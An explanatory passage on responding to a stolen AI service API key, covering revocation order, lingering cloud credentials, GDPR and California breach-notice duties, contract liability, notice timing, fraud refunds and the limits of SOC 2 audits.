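Cancelling keys that are still in use can disrupt the services that rely on them. In August 2026, a routine cleanup program at the search company Lucidworks accidentally cancelled the credentials of active connections by marking those connections for deletion. Lucidworks (2026) reports that this disrupted several products and disabled widgets on customers' own websites. The company took two days to stop the program.

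Railway's *Rotate API Keys and Database Credentials Without Downtime* gives a safe order for routine rotation: creating the new key, moving every program to it, checking that they work, and only then revoking the old one. After a theft, that order leaves the thief with a working key until the changeover is finished. At $2,000 a minute, a two-hour changeover could cost $240,000. If somebody is already misusing the key, Brightmoor should revoke it first and accept the outage. If the key may have leaked but there is no sign of misuse, a short overlap is reasonable, provided the old key has a low spending cap or works only from known addresses.

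The new key also shouldn't go back to the breached service until the intruder is out, or the thief may simply collect it.

Revoking a stolen key can leave the thief with other access. A thief who used the key to take on a role may hold a temporary credential that works for up to 12 hours on AWS. To end it early, the key's owner has to add a rule to the role that rejects every session started before a chosen time. Thieves also create accounts of their own. UA.News reports that the thieves who used Moore's decoys tried this, and in one break-in that Mandiant investigated, the new account looked like an internal tool for reducing bills. After revoking the stolen key, the owner therefore has to look for new users, roles and keys.

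The simplest final check is to try the old key and make sure it fails. Braintrust told customers to confirm a replacement by looking at the timestamp on its settings page, according to SecurityWeek, but a new timestamp shows only that somebody changed the stored copy. The researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some keys stolen in the March LiteLLM compromise still worked nearly five months later, even though victims had publicly claimed to have replaced them all (24 Канал, *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць*, 2026).

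### What the law and the contract require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Brightmoor is the controller and the training service is the processor. After a breach of personal data, the service must tell Brightmoor "without undue delay", but the law sets no limit in hours.

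Brightmoor then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. European regulators generally count the 72 hours from when the processor informs the controller. If the breach puts people at high risk, Brightmoor must also tell those people, unless the thief can't decrypt the data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

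California requires a company that stores personal information for someone else to tell the information's owner immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026 the owner has had 30 days to tell the affected residents, with more time if it needs to establish the scope or if the police ask it to wait. Uber reported its breach to the state's Attorney General on 10 November, 28 days after its investigators worked out what the intruder had done.

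California's definition of personal information is also narrower than the GDPR's. It includes a name combined with a driver's licence number or medical details, but it might not include a chat with only a name, a home address and a door code, which the GDPR would cover.

Neither law is much help to a company whose AI key has leaked, because such a key is not normally personal data. Whether the service must warn Brightmoor therefore depends mostly on their contract. Contracts often promise notice without undue delay or within one to three days, but in many the notice period starts only when the supplier has confirmed a breach of "customer data". A clause that explicitly covers stored credentials, with a notice period that starts when the supplier reasonably suspects a breach, would protect Brightmoor better.

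Contracts also commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous year, sometimes with a higher limit for data breaches. If Brightmoor had paid $6,000 and a thief spent $80,000 with its key, Brightmoor would still lose $74,000 under the basic limit.

### Early notice or accurate notice

A service that warns customers on the first day will get some details wrong, while one that waits for a complete list gives thieves time to use the keys. Suppose replacing a key costs a customer $200 in staff time and a stolen key leads to an average loss of $10,000. If p is the chance that the thief has this customer's key, a warning is worth sending when

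p × $10,000 > $200

or when p is above 2%. Railway warned everyone, and later found that the attacker had decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces. With these invented costs, the blanket warning was close to break-even in hindsight, and Railway could not have known the percentage on the first day. OpenCode instead emailed only the 1.4% of users it believed were affected and told the rest that they were safe, according to Financiarul's *Clienții Railway trebuie să revoce și să înlocuiască cheile de acces* (2026). This spared most users the work, but the others had to trust an investigation that was one day old.

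A company that waits before telling customers can still get the facts wrong. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that Mixpanel, which analysed website visits for OpenAI, reported an intrusion on 9 November 2025 but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI first announced that no ChatGPT users were affected, then clarified that the data included a limited number of them, such as people who had contacted its help centre.

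A service can avoid much of this conflict by sending two notices. The first should go out within hours to everyone whose keys the intruder could have reached, with a list of the keys to replace. The second, identifying whose personal data was stolen, can come later, because people can't change a stolen date of birth and need the details to be right. The GDPR lets companies report to regulators in stages.

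Fireworks' first notice to Notion suggested that the files held only test data. An early warning should leave out such reassurance until the evidence supports it.

### Who pays for the fraud

US law limits a cardholder's liability for fraudulent credit card charges to $50. No comparable rule seems to protect the owner of an AI key, so a theft could cost the owner anything from nothing to thousands of dollars, depending on the provider's terms and goodwill. After the Railway theft, AWS and Google started refunds under their fraud policies, but OpenRouter refused. OpenAI and another provider, SpaceXSI, were reviewing claims one by one, while Anthropic was still in discussions when Railway published its report, according to iTnews.

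Railway promised to cover the difference, but a company may not be able to keep such a promise. Zeabur's founder also promised compensation, according to OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026), and the company then decided to close.

Customers who never pay for fraud have little reason to set a cap or revoke old keys, which is a fair argument against refunding everything. But the provider is often the only party that can see a thousand customers' keys in use from the same address, and it can refuse the calls. A refund also costs the provider less than the amount billed, since list prices usually include a profit. A sensible split would make the provider responsible for spending above a cap it applies by default, and the customer responsible for spending below it. The service that lost the key should repay the customer's share.

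### What a security certificate covers

Customers often rely on certificates because they can't inspect a training service themselves. The most common in the US is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001, an international standard, certifies that a company has a system for finding and managing its security risks.

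These reports are useful evidence that a company reviews staff access, keeps logs and has a plan for a break-in. They don't show that no intruder is inside its systems, or that it has deleted a particular customer's checkpoints. The auditor tests a sample, and the company chooses which systems to include. Many SOC 2 reports also leave out the controls of the company's own cloud providers. A report with those limits could be accurate and still miss both weak points in the second Fireworks intrusion, which came through a cloud provider and reached development machines. Before relying on a report, Brightmoor should check that the report covers the systems that will hold its chats and keys.
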